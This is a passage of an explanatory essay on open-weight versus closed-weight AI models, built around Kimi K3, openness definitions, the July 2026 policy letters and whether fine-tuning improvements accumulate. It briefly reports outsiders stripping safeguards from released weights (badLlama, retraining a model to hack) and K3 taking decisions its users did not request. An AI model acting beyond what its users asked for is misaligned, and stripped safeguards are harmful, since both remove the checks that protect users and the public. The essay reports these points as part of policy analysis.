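# Open-weight and closed-weight frontier AI: who can contribute to a released model, and what fine-tuning it makes possible

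## What a model release contains: running a model and developing one

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes a passage, computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. Models differ mostly in their weights, the numbers set during training. The weights and the architecture, which is the fixed arrangement of calculations that use them, together determine a model's output. Chatbots and coding assistants are language models with other software around them, and so are agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

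Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed-weight, meaning that the weights stay on servers the companies control and outsiders can only send text in and receive text back. The Chinese companies Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba make many of their models open-weight by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Companies have moved between the two practices for years. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-1 in 2018, held back those of GPT-2 for nine months, kept GPT-3 closed, and then published the weights of the two gpt-oss models in 2025. In *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, the analyst firm RedMonk counted 51% of the 96 models it was tracking in September 2026 as open in some way.

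People often call open-weight models "open source", by analogy with programs such as the Linux operating system, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. The analogy holds for only some uses of a model, depending on how developers make the model and what each step produces.

### From raw text to a working product

Developers first gather web pages, books, scientific papers and program code, remove duplicates and junk, and decide in what proportions to mix the rest. This stage produces a dataset and the code that filtered it. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a model with one trillion parameters (individual weights) released in July 2025, on 15.5 trillion tokens of text, according to the company's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025).

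Pretraining, the largest training run, then adjusts the weights until the model predicts this text well. Write the text as a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, …, and the weights as θ. The run searches for values of θ that make the following sum small:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each term is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. An open-weight release hands outsiders θ and, unless the developer adds it, no part of x. Nor can they work backwards from θ to x. The legal scholars and engineers Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, describe the fitting of a neural network as lossy compression of its training data, and compare the outsider's position to that of someone trying to recover a recipe from a finished cake. (Models do memorise some passages word for word, but these fragments do not add up to the dataset.)

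Pretraining produces a base model in the strict sense, which continues text fluently but has no settled habit of answering. A user who types a question may get an answer or a list of further questions. The run also leaves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way, and experimental knowledge. Before training Kimi K3, its model of July 2026, Moonshot searched again for the best batch size, learning rate, ratio of training tokens to parameters and model shape. It also compared two schedules for lowering the learning rate, tuning each separately to make the comparison fair. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, a secondary account of the technical report, credits the new architecture and settings together with reaching the same prediction error as K2 with about 2.5 times less computation. Someone planning the next model would want the records of those trials, including the failures,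 but nobody can recover them from the finished weights.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The developer assembles examples of the behaviour it wants, such as questions with good answers or complete records of an agent finishing a task, and trains the base model to reproduce them. According to Neurohive, specialised models from earlier Kimi generations wrote many of the examples for K3, and Moonshot then put them through several rounds of checking and human annotation. This stage produces the dataset of examples and a model that follows instructions.

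In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Moonshot did this for K3 in three domains (general tasks, general agents and coding agents) at three levels of reasoning effort each, producing nine expert models. It then trained a single model to match all nine, a process called distillation. This stage produces new weights and requires a large stock of environments, which remain afterwards. Each environment is a task with its files, tools and grader. Neurohive reports that Moonshot started about 51 million sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) from some 1.5 million different disk images during K3's training and evaluation.

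Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning make up most of post-training. After post-training, the developer deploys the model by compressing the weights so that they take less memory, writing software to serve them to many users at once, adding a harness for agentic work and perhaps filters against misuse, and opening the service. Deployment produces a product and ongoing evidence of where the model fails, which only whoever runs the service can see.

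### Running, adapting, rebuilding, contributing

An outsider who wants to run a model needs its weights, a description of its architecture, and inference code, which is the software that performs the calculation. The main remaining obstacle is hardware. For K3, Moonshot recommends a cluster of 64 or more accelerators. Companies that own such clusters acted quickly. On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot released the weights, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models.

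Adapting a model means changing its weights, usually by fine-tuning them on new examples or tasks. To do this, an outsider needs the weights, training software that can handle the architecture, and their own data, but not the developer's training data. Nobel and colleagues give the example of engineers who specialise a general model in Stephen Sondheim's lyrics by training it on his musicals. They also mention badLlama, a version of Meta's Llama from which outsiders stripped the safeguards. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Ding and colleagues, 2025), based on interviews with the developers of 14 open models, lists other ways to adapt a model using its weights: compressing it for smaller machines, distilling it into a smaller model, or altering its structure to suit particular hardware. All of these produce derivative models.

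Rebuilding a model requires much more than running it. To reproduce the weights, or to produce different ones by changing an early decision, an outsider needs the training data or a description detailed enough to reassemble it, the code that filtered and mixed the data, the training code, and the settings for every stage. Checkpoints and logs let the outsider check that the new run is following the original. Even then, the copy will be equivalent but not identical, because small differences in hardware and in the order of calculations make the two runs diverge.

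Contributing to a model's next version requires a developer who accepts outside work, whatever files have been released. Open-source software projects accept such work through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review and may merge. Nobel and colleagues point to Intel and AMD, which regularly send the Linux project code that supports their own chips, so that each company's work benefits every Linux user. They argue that open weights cannot support the same practice, because contributors who cannot experiment with the training data cannot predict how a change will affect the whole model. That is a good reason why nobody submits edited weights the way people submit edited code, but developers can still accept other contributions, such as datasets, tests or training software, and a few projects do. More than 1,000 people from 66 countries joined the BigScience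 Workshop, which built the BLOOM model with subsidised time on a French supercomputer. A newer project, Marin, develops its models in public on the code-hosting site GitHub, with pull requests and community review. Linåker and colleagues treat both as exceptions, noting that most open models follow a "develop-then-release" pattern, with little collaboration before the release.

### Three cases

Kimi K3 is more open than a closed model but less open than Olmo 3, a family of fully open models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in November 2025.

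| | Typical closed model | Kimi K3 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer publishes | Access to a service; documents on performance and safety | Post-trained weights, technical report, infrastructure code | Weights from each main stage, training data, training code, intermediate checkpoints |
| Run it | Only through the provider or its partners | Yes, with a cluster | Yes, on far smaller machines |
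| Adapt it | Only if the provider sells fine-tuning, and on its terms | Yes | Yes, starting from any published stage |
| Rebuild it | No | No: the training data is missing | Yes, given the computing power |
| Contribute to the next version | No public process | No public process for the model itself | Ai2 decides, but others can train their own successor |

Moonshot AI opened K3 to paying users on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July (*Kimi K3*, 2026). For those eleven days K3 was in practice a closed model. RedMonk puts the usual delay between launch and weight release at 10 to 14 days for Chinese models. It finds that American developers have frequently taken a hundred days or more, when they release weights at all.

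On 27 July Moonshot published the weights, a 47-page technical report and some of the software it had used to train the model. The company's statement, which Wallstreetcn republished in Chinese as *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day"), names three pieces of infrastructure. MoonEP moves data between processors during training and keeps their loads equal. FlashKDA, which Moonshot had already published, is a fast implementation of the model's attention mechanism, the part of the architecture that relates each token to earlier ones. AgentENV runs the sandboxes in which agents practise, and can pause, copy and resume them. An independent inventory in Diogenes's *Kimi K3* lists six engineering repositories in total, under the permissive MIT and Apache-2.0 licences, including two that K3 itself wrote as demonstrations.

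The release contains much more than the weights. The report covers the architecture and post-training method and includes ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one component to measure what it contributes. A rival laboratory could use MoonEP to train its own model, and Moonshot says it hopes people will. But according to Neurohive, Moonshot described how it collected its training datasets and did not publish them. AgentENV runs environments but does not supply the tasks or graders, so a company that installs it still has to write or buy them.

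### Which weights: before or after post-training

"Weights" can mean the model at any point in its training, and developers differ in which version they publish. Moonshot published two versions of K2. In its model card, *Kimi K2 Base*, the company recommends the base version to researchers and builders who want full control over fine-tuning, and the post-trained instruct version to people who want a chat or agent model that works immediately. Moonshot released less with its next model, and the abstract of *Kimi K2.5* (2026) mentions only the release of "our post-trained checkpoints".

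The release of K3, the successor to K2.5, appears to contain a single post-trained model, although the phrase "the full Kimi K3 model weights" in the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), could suggest weights from every training stage. In its model card, *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI describes a model that always reasons before it answers, a behavior that comes from post-training. According to the card, Moonshot also trained K3 to work with weights stored in a four-bit format from supervised fine-tuning onward. The download size is consistent with a single model in that format, since Willison gives it as 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits for each of the 2.8 trillion parameters. Neither the card nor the release statement lists a separate base version.

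For many users the missing base model is no loss. Someone building a coding agent would rather start from a model that has already been through Moonshot's reinforcement learning than repeat it. The base model matters most to people whose plans conflict with the effects of post-training, which can be quite specific. During K3's training, Moonshot always gave the model its own earlier reasoning along with the conversation, and it warns that K3's output may become highly unstable if a harness leaves that reasoning out. Moonshot also warns of "excessive proactiveness", meaning that K3 may make decisions the user did not ask for, because its training stressed long and difficult tasks. Anyone who fine-tunes K3 must work around both traits or train them away. A company that wants to continue pretraining on, say, medical literature would also have to restore skills that post-training added, since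 training on plain text tends to wear them down, and it would have to do so without Moonshot's examples and environments.

Researchers also need a model's base checkpoint to learn what post-training contributes, because they have to test the model before and after. Moonshot's staff had a related problem in 2025. When they compared K2's base model with other pretrained models, they had to use Qwen2.5-72B, an older Alibaba model, because Alibaba had not published the base checkpoint of its larger Qwen3-235B-A22B.

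### Two definitions of openness

The word "open" is vague on its own because a release can contain so many combinations of materials, and two organisations have tried to define it. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998, issued version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under this definition, people must be able to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must provide the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

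The definition does not require developers to release the training data itself. Developers often have no right to republish copyrighted books or medical records, and requiring release would have excluded every model trained on them. In place of such data, the developer must describe where it came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered, and must say where others can obtain whatever is public or for sale. A model trained partly on private records could therefore meet the definition even though no outsider could ever assemble the same dataset and rebuild the model exactly.

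The Model Openness Framework, which researchers working with the Linux Foundation proposed in 2024, sorts models into three classes according to which components of code, data and documentation the developer has published under open licences. The lowest class, Open Model, covers the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation. Open Tooling adds the code for training, testing and running the model. Open Science, the highest, adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, intermediate checkpoints and a research paper. The classes fit the four aims fairly well, because the lowest is enough for running and adapting a model and only the highest gives outsiders what they need to rebuild it. Neither scheme requires a developer to accept contributions.

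Both schemes also test the licence, and a model can pass on its licence but fail on the material released with it, or the reverse. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla study carry licences the Initiative has approved, but adds that this does not show that the models meet its definition for AI. K3 fails on both. It comes without the data or a sufficient account of it, and its licence requires large businesses that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Willison observes that Moonshot consistently writes "open weight" and never "open source".

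### The "preferred form" dispute

The definitions reflect a disagreement about what a model's source code is. The Initiative's older definition for software requires developers to supply a program in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. The rule exists because people normally run software as a binary, a file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from readable code. A programmer can alter a binary only with difficulty, so a company that distributes the binary alone has not opened its source.

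Nobel and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.2 does not satisfy this rule. In their view, weights allow tinkering, but deeper changes require the training data. They argue that without the data, even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used Llama 2 to build something as good as Llama 3. Similarly, a company might want a model that knows nothing about its competitors. Fine-tuning can teach a model not to mention them, but the most reliable method is to delete every reference to them from the training text and train again.

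People who regard the weights as the preferred form for modifying a model argue that anyone who wants to change its behaviour, including the company that made it, fine-tunes the weights, since a new pretraining run costs vastly more. On this view, retraining produces a new model rather than modifying the old one. If the developer has published the weights and suitable code under a free licence, outsiders have the same thing that the developer's own engineers would use to modify the model. The usual reply is that expense cannot settle the matter, because a program that cost $100,000 to compile would still be a binary, not source code.

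The case of Llama 2 supports Nobel and colleagues less than they suggest, because the engineer lacked more than data. Training Llama 3 also took computing power that few organisations besides Meta could afford, and a published dataset would not have supplied it. Nobel and colleagues also go too far when they say that changing a model's architecture is impossible with the weights alone. Engineers do remove or replace layers in released models, then repair the damage with further training. However, this method suits limited changes and gives the engineer no control over what the model originally learned.

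Moonshot's practice suggests that the preferred form for modifying a model depends on the modification. Moonshot made K2.5 by continuing to pretrain K2's base weights on images and text. K3 has a different design, with 93 layers instead of K2's 61, 896 expert sub-networks instead of 384, and a new attention mechanism, so Moonshot went back to data and training code. The Open Source AI Definition covers both cases by counting weights, code and data information together as the preferred form. Outsiders who have only K3's published weights are worse placed than Moonshot for either kind of work, because they have no dataset to start again from and no base checkpoint like the one Moonshot used for K2.5.

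## Three views of what released weights give to others

Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 let outsiders run and adapt the model but not rebuild it. People who work on AI mostly accept that description but disagree about how much it matters that outsiders can't rebuild the model. Some think most organisations only need to run and adapt a model, which the weights let them do. Others reply that a developer who withholds the data and code is only distributing a finished product in another way. A third group doubts that outsiders' work on a model can build up over the years as work on open-source software does.

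### Kimi K3 and the letter of 24 July 2026

All three positions came to prominence in the summer of 2026, after K3 gave American officials a reason to consider restricting Chinese models. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* notes that it scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than its rivals. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had revived efforts inside the administration to impose what would amount to a ban. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have denied Americans access to their models without a licence. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), officials had also considered an executive order that would have let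 American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.

Companies that depended on the models objected quickly. On 22 July the Little Tech Association and 179 start-ups published a letter against a ban. 虎嗅网's Chinese commentary *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* ("China's open weights and the American AI industry", 2026) relays the letter's main claim that nearly half of the start-ups surveyed had built products directly on Chinese open-weight models and that a full ban would put many of them out of business.

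A more prominent letter followed on 24 July. Nvidia's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25 signatories. Nvidia and Dell sell hardware, and Microsoft rents out computing power. Meta, Mistral, Arcee AI and Reflection develop models. Perplexity and Replit build products on models, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that do the same. The Linux Foundation, Mozilla and Hugging Face, the site from which most people download open models, also signed, but no university did. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Shepard observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) that they mentioned neither China nor Moonshot and appealed instead to American competitiveness.

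OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that these three companies sell the leading closed models and would gain most from a crackdown. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* had described OpenAI and Anthropic as aligned in warning officials about powerful open-weight models, although an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that China's advances were "not an argument against openness". OpenAI and Google then signed over the weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy listed more than 270 names, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic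 of using safety concerns to defend its business model.

The signatories had commercial reasons of their own. Shepard notes that wider use of open models means more chip sales for Nvidia, and later signatories such as CoreWeave, Together AI and Fireworks AI earn money by renting out computing power or running open models for customers. A commercial interest is a reason to check an argument carefully, but someone profits from each of the answers here.

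The government has not banned the models. A White House framework has developers cooperate with officials before releasing a powerful model, and Axios reported in August that the framework explicitly rules out any restriction on open models after release. In November a Reuters story carried in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, described a milder idea than a ban, requiring American companies to disclose publicly that they use Chinese models. Two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives had by then opened an investigation into such use. They wrote to companies including Airbnb and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor.

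### Weights to adapt, own and compete with

The signatories of the July letter see open weights as a foundation for AI, much as the open-source software of the 1980s was for the internet. Users of that software could study, change and improve the programs they ran, and the result now supports most of the internet.

In this view, a start-up, hospital or university starts with an advanced model that someone else has trained. It uses the largest models only for the hardest problems and smaller, specialised ones for everything else, so it does not pay frontier prices for routine work. The signatories think this will matter more as AI takes on billions of everyday tasks. Airbnb already works somewhat like this. Its customer-service agent uses Qwen, an Alibaba model, though the company told Reuters that its AI activity runs overwhelmingly on American models. It also said that American providers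 host the few Chinese models it uses and keep the data separate.

Open weights also change who can sell a model. The developer of a closed model decides who may offer it and at what price. Once weights are public, any company with suitable hardware can sell the model if the licence allows it, and sellers have to compete on price, speed and reliability. Seven providers, for example, offered K3 on the day its weights came out. The competition extends to chips, as the signatories predicted. Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source*, reported a day after the release that K3 could already run on a system built from Alibaba's own processors and on a platform that uses Huawei's.

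Ownership may be the most important part of the case. A company that builds its work around a closed model depends on the provider's prices, rules and continued permission, and may lose its fine-tuning if it leaves. A company with the weights can keep its data on its own machines and keep the fine-tuned model for as long as it likes. The blogger Scott Alexander makes the point about individuals in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten. He regards open weights as the only way an AI can truly belong to its user, and thinks they could determine whether people live alongside advanced AI as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

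A provider can lose control of access too. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) reports that a Commerce Department order in 2026 forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. Such an order could not remove a model from the machines of people who had already downloaded it.

The signatories concede that this permanence is also a danger, because a developer cannot recall released weights and will struggle to trace modified copies. They respond that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that a large community of outside researchers can find weaknesses and develop safeguards. They add that relying on a few closed models concentrates the risk, since each can be breached or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

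The letter contains no figures to support any of this. 虎嗅网 reports that 80% of the American start-ups that pitched to Andreessen Horowitz with products built on open models had used Chinese ones, and that Chinese models accounted for as much as 46% of tokens in American use. These figures are good evidence that people want cheap access to capable models, but weaker evidence about adaptation, because a company that sends its text to an unmodified K3 counts the same as one that has spent months fine-tuning it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", since researchers can modify and study open-weight models more freely than closed ones.

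The economic arguments do not depend on the full comparison with open-source software. The signatories write that a broad community can examine open-weight models and "improve them over time", but they do not explain how one user's improvement would reach other users or the developer's next model. They also ask the government to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, none of which a release of weights provides.

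### "Open distribution"

James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), agrees with much of the letter. He calls a closed frontier model "the ultimate walled garden" and expects its users to find leaving harder the longer they stay, because the provider accumulates their data and history. But he thinks the signatories should have gone further. In the article Stanford HAI published on 4 August, he grants that people can download open weights, run them privately and keep their data to themselves, but says they still cannot see how the developer built the model, what it learned from or why it behaves as it does. He therefore calls this "open distribution" rather than an open model.

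Landay wants releases to meet the Open Science standard, the top class of the Model Openness Framework. The institute would, however, accept a thorough description of the training data that outsiders can audit instead of the data itself. It also wants outside researchers and communities to have a real way to contribute to the work. Nearly all the models that American and Chinese laboratories release fall well short of this standard.

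Landay's reasons are mainly scientific. Without the data, nobody can trace a model's cultural assumptions to the text that produced them or audit how fairly that text represents different populations. Researchers outside the large laboratories also can't try a new architecture at the scale where new behaviour appears, so they can only observe a finished system and make guesses about it. He also argues that almost every major advance in the design of modern models, including the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), came from published research that others could question and extend.

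The history supports publishing methods more than it supports publishing data. A laboratory can learn a new attention mechanism from a technical report such as Moonshot's without seeing any training data. Landay's examples of blocked research are a stronger argument for publishing data, because studying how data shape a model requires the data, however well the developer has described the architecture.

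Landay also worries that if "open" comes to mean only "downloadable", the world will have exchanged one group of closed laboratories for another in a different country, a political problem because everyone would still depend on what a few companies decided to put into their models. He thinks universities should build and study leading systems themselves, because they can work on projects that take longer than a product cycle and pursue questions that will never earn revenue.

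In *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar case with examples of what people cannot do with only the weights. He wrote it in August 2026, after Meta released an open-weight model and *The New York Times* called it open-source. Like Nobel and colleagues, he compares the weights to a cake without its recipe. People can add icing and fruit, but they cannot change the ingredients. His examples of models that deserve the name open-source are Olmo and Nvidia's Nemotron, which come with their data and training recipes.

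Some of his examples are changes that a developer might want to make, and others are checks that a regulator or scientist might want to run. They call for different materials:

| Aim | What an outsider would need besides the weights |
|---|---|
| Remove all Reddit text from training, to test whether the model becomes safer | The data, the code that prepared and trained on it, and a new pretraining run |
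| Filter out common law before training, so that the model does not confuse it with statute | The same |
| Apply a large company's training process to one's own data | The full training code and settings, and the computing power to use them |
| Look for bias, copyrighted works or instructions relevant to bioweapons in the training text | Permission to search the data |
| Find out whether the answers to a benchmark were in the training text | Permission to search the data |
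| Measure how much of a model's output repeats its training text and how much goes beyond it | Permission to search the data, and the model's outputs to compare with them |

Withholding data does the most obvious harm to the checks. A scientist who suspects that a model has already seen a test could search the training text for the answers, if it were available, without training anything. With only the weights, the scientist can prompt the model and look for signs of memorisation, but a model that fails to reproduce a passage may still have learned from it. Marcus considers the difference between repeating and generalising arguably the central question in AI, and only the developer can investigate it directly.

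Even with the data, most people could not afford the pretraining run that the changes require. They might learn as much from a smaller model whose developer had published everything.

Marcus also exaggerates slightly when he says that post-training is all anyone can do with an open-weight model, since people can continue its pretraining or change its layers too. Moonshot's technical report and training software give others part of what they need to use the company's process on their own data. But Marcus overstates what outsiders receive when he assumes they get the base model, which K3's users apparently did not.

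Someone who agrees with the July letter could accept every row of the table without changing their mind. A law firm does not care whether Reddit made its model less safe, as long as the model drafts contracts well. It might care more if it learned that the model confused statute with common law and that fine-tuning could not fully correct this. It is hard to judge from Marcus's examples or the letter how often businesses run into such a limit.

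### Why outside work may not add up

Landay and Marcus think a fuller release would give AI the advantages of open-source software. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has doubted since at least 2025 that those advantages carry over in the same way.

The advantage is that improvements accumulate. Once the maintainers of Linux merge a programmer's fix, every later version contains it and the next programmer builds on that code. Thousands of small fixes add up because people can read the code, see what a change will affect and keep separate changes from interfering with one another.

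Amodei addressed the comparison with open-source software in a July 2025 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). Kantrowitz asked about the risk that customers might replace Anthropic's models with free ones if those became good enough. Amodei answered that investors were reasoning from an earlier generation of technology. People can read a program's source code, he said, but they cannot see inside a model in the same way, so the benefits of many contributors doing "additive" work do not quite follow. He called openness a "red herring" and said that when a new model such as DeepSeek's appeared, he asked only whether it was better than Anthropic's at the tasks that mattered.

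He gave no more detail than that, but the arithmetic of fine-tuning shows what the difficulty might be. Let θ₀ stand for the weights that a developer releases. One group trains them further on contracts and obtains θ₀ + Δ₁, where Δ₁ is the list of changes to the individual numbers. Another group trains the same weights on chemistry and obtains θ₀ + Δ₂. In software, two such contributions to different parts of a program would usually work together. Here both groups may have changed many of the same numbers, and nothing guarantees that

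θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂

will be good at contracts and chemistry. Engineers do combine fine-tuned models in roughly this way, sometimes successfully, but they have to test the result because they cannot predict it by reading the changes.

The changes can also go out of date. Because K3 has a different design from K2, Δ₁ for K2 adjusts numbers that have no counterparts in K3. Anyone who fine-tuned K2 and wants the same specialist skill in K3 must train again, though they can reuse their examples and environments. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, traces the problem to a lack of feedback from a model's users to its developer.

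Amodei also said in the interview that an open model is not free, because somebody has to run it, and large models are difficult to run quickly. He added that providers of closed models increasingly sell services for which people would otherwise want the weights. Customers can already fine-tune some closed models on cloud services, and Anthropic was considering ways to let them examine a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. If such services became good enough, a company could specialise a model without having its weights, though it would still need the provider's permission.

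The interview is weak evidence because Amodei runs a company that sells closed models, was answering a question about threats to its revenue, and offered no cases of outside work failing to accumulate. His argument that the weights are unreadable also differs from Landay and Marcus's argument about missing data. Publishing the data would let outsiders run experiments and check what the model had learned from, but it would not make the weights readable or make two sets of changes compatible.

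Alexander, who has no model to sell, reaches a similar conclusion about accumulation. At the end of his Astral Codex Ten essay, he explains why he and others opposed OpenAI's plan in 2016 to share its work openly. They expected advanced AI to consist of clever algorithms that could leak, so anyone with a copy would have had their own frontier laboratory. Instead, progress came to depend on training runs and enormous computing power. As a result, Alexander writes, people can use an open-weight model "but not improve upon it".

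Taken literally, the remark is too strong, and Alexander's own essay contradicts it. He warns earlier that anybody can download a model trained not to hack and retrain it to "hack all day long", which a hacker would consider an improvement. The remark makes better sense as a claim about the frontier, meaning that outsiders can change what a model does but cannot make it generally more capable, as its developer does with each new version. Alexander finds this reassuring. He puts the best open-weight models about six months behind the best closed ones and expects the gap to persist, which would give the leading laboratories and governments some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. Someone who hopes that open models will end the dominance of a few companies should find the same claim discouraging.

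Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) argue that last point further in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature*. The paper examines the models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power that go into AI, and what openness can change about each. They accept that the most open systems offer transparency and let people reuse and extend existing models, but conclude that openness alone does not change the concentration of power in the industry, because a few companies control most of what it takes to build a large model and bring it to users. They add that large technology companies turned many earlier open-source projects to their own advantage, and that talk of "open" AI can strengthen the same companies.

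The paper's argument is compatible with outsiders producing a great deal of valuable work on a released model, since most of the profit could still go to the companies that own the data centres. The paper also describes powerful companies using claims about openness to shape policy, some saying that openness is good for innovation and others that it is bad for safety. The July letter and the lobbying that preceded it fit that description closely.

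K3 partly supports the paper. Moonshot is a start-up, and by giving away a model close to the American frontier it put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic that a closed Chinese service might not have. But few people own the hardware K3 needs, so most will rent access to the model from a company that does. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all signed the letter, had reason to welcome that.

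### Amodei on a ban

On 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Amodei denied wanting the US government to ban open models. Some people had assumed he did, because he considered openness commercially irrelevant and had warned about its dangers. In a statement published by Anthropic, he wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". Such models are useful to businesses, developers and researchers, who pay only for the computing power to run them.

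In the statement, Amodei describes two fears and explains why banning American businesses from using Chinese models would address neither. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or domestic repression. Whether that government publishes the weights is irrelevant, and the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret. His other fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious flaws in their goals. He thinks open weights could make these risks worse, since developers can hardly monitor or restrict their use and can never withdraw them. But legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks, so the ban would mainly protect American AI companies from competition.

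Amodei also proposed that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and act against the industrial-scale distillation of rivals' models. He wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed and from any country. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He left the question of whether open models are riskier to those tests, and mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio into training methods that might make open releases safer.

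His position had moved a little since the 2025 interview, in which he dismissed openness as the wrong way to think about competition. In the statement he agreed with the July letter that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and that they widen access and give customers more control. He disagreed with the signatories about safety, because he does not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He is particularly concerned about biology, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence against it would take years.

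The signatories were more cautious than this reply implies. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, and they too called for rigorous evaluation. In practice, they and Amodei differ on when the rules should take effect. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants the tests to come before release because nobody can take the weights back afterwards.

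That same fact complicates his opposition to a ban. If a closed model does badly in a test, its provider can add filters, limit who uses it or withdraw it later. The developer of an open model has fewer options, and the surest is not to publish. Alexander calls the Anthropic statement ambiguous for a related reason. He writes that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so Anthropic's approval of open-weight models without dangerous capabilities may soon exclude the best ones. Just Security takes the argument for testing further and proposes that the United States could allow Chinese and American models into its market only if they pass.

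### The facts in dispute

This disagreement is partly about values, such as how much risk of misuse a society should accept in return for independence from a few companies, but much of the rest depends on facts.

The signatories' comparison with Linux holds only if outsiders' work gets back into the models that everyone builds on. Amodei and Alexander think it mostly does not. Has outsiders' work ever improved a later base model, and if so, what kind of work was it? Landay and Marcus expect much more from a release that includes data, code and checkpoints. Have people used such releases to discover or build things they could not have with weights alone?

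Alexander's distinction between using a model and improving it raises the question of whether fine-tuning gives a model new abilities or only brings out what pretraining had already put there. Either way, the letter's promise of specialised models that organisations own depends on how good those models become, and on how many organisations have the hardware, skills, data and legal permission to make them. If only a handful do, Widder and colleagues have the stronger argument about power. If customers can get nearly the same results by fine-tuning a closed model through its provider, as Amodei suggested, the weights matter less than the signatories believe.

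The dispute about safety is about what people do to a model's safeguards once they can change its weights, and whether anyone can build safeguards that survive those changes. The July letter does not cover the question of who pays for training. The companies that host K3 can compete on price partly because they did not pay to train it, and someone will have to pay to train its successor.

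## Whether outside improvements reach the base model

Some of the work outsiders do on a released model reaches later models. When developers train again, they use other people's software, data, tests and published methods. They almost never use the fine-tuned weights, partly because of the arithmetic of neural networks and partly because most users have moved to a newer model by then.

### Patches and changes to weights

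A programmer who fixes a bug in Linux sends the maintainers a patch, a short file listing the lines to remove and the lines to put in their place. A maintainer can read it and question any line. Automated tests then run the changed program and show whether anything has stopped working. If someone else has edited the same lines, the version-control software reports a conflict and a person decides what to keep.

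Fine-tuning usually uses gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights a little at every step, so a full record of the change is as long as the model. For Kimi K2, that record would be a trillion small numbers, none of which a reviewer could interpret.

A model with two weights shows what can happen when people combine such changes. The model outputs w₁ × w₂. Both weights start at 1, so the output is 1, but it should be 2. One contributor sets w₁ to 2, and another, working separately, sets w₂ to 2. Either change alone corrects the output. A maintainer who wants to use both can add them to the original model or average the two modified models.

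| Version | w₁ | w₂ | Output (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First contributor's | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Second contributor's | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both changes added | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Average of the two models | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Adding the changes leaves the model further from the target than it was at the start. If a is the change to w₁ and b the change to w₂, the output is

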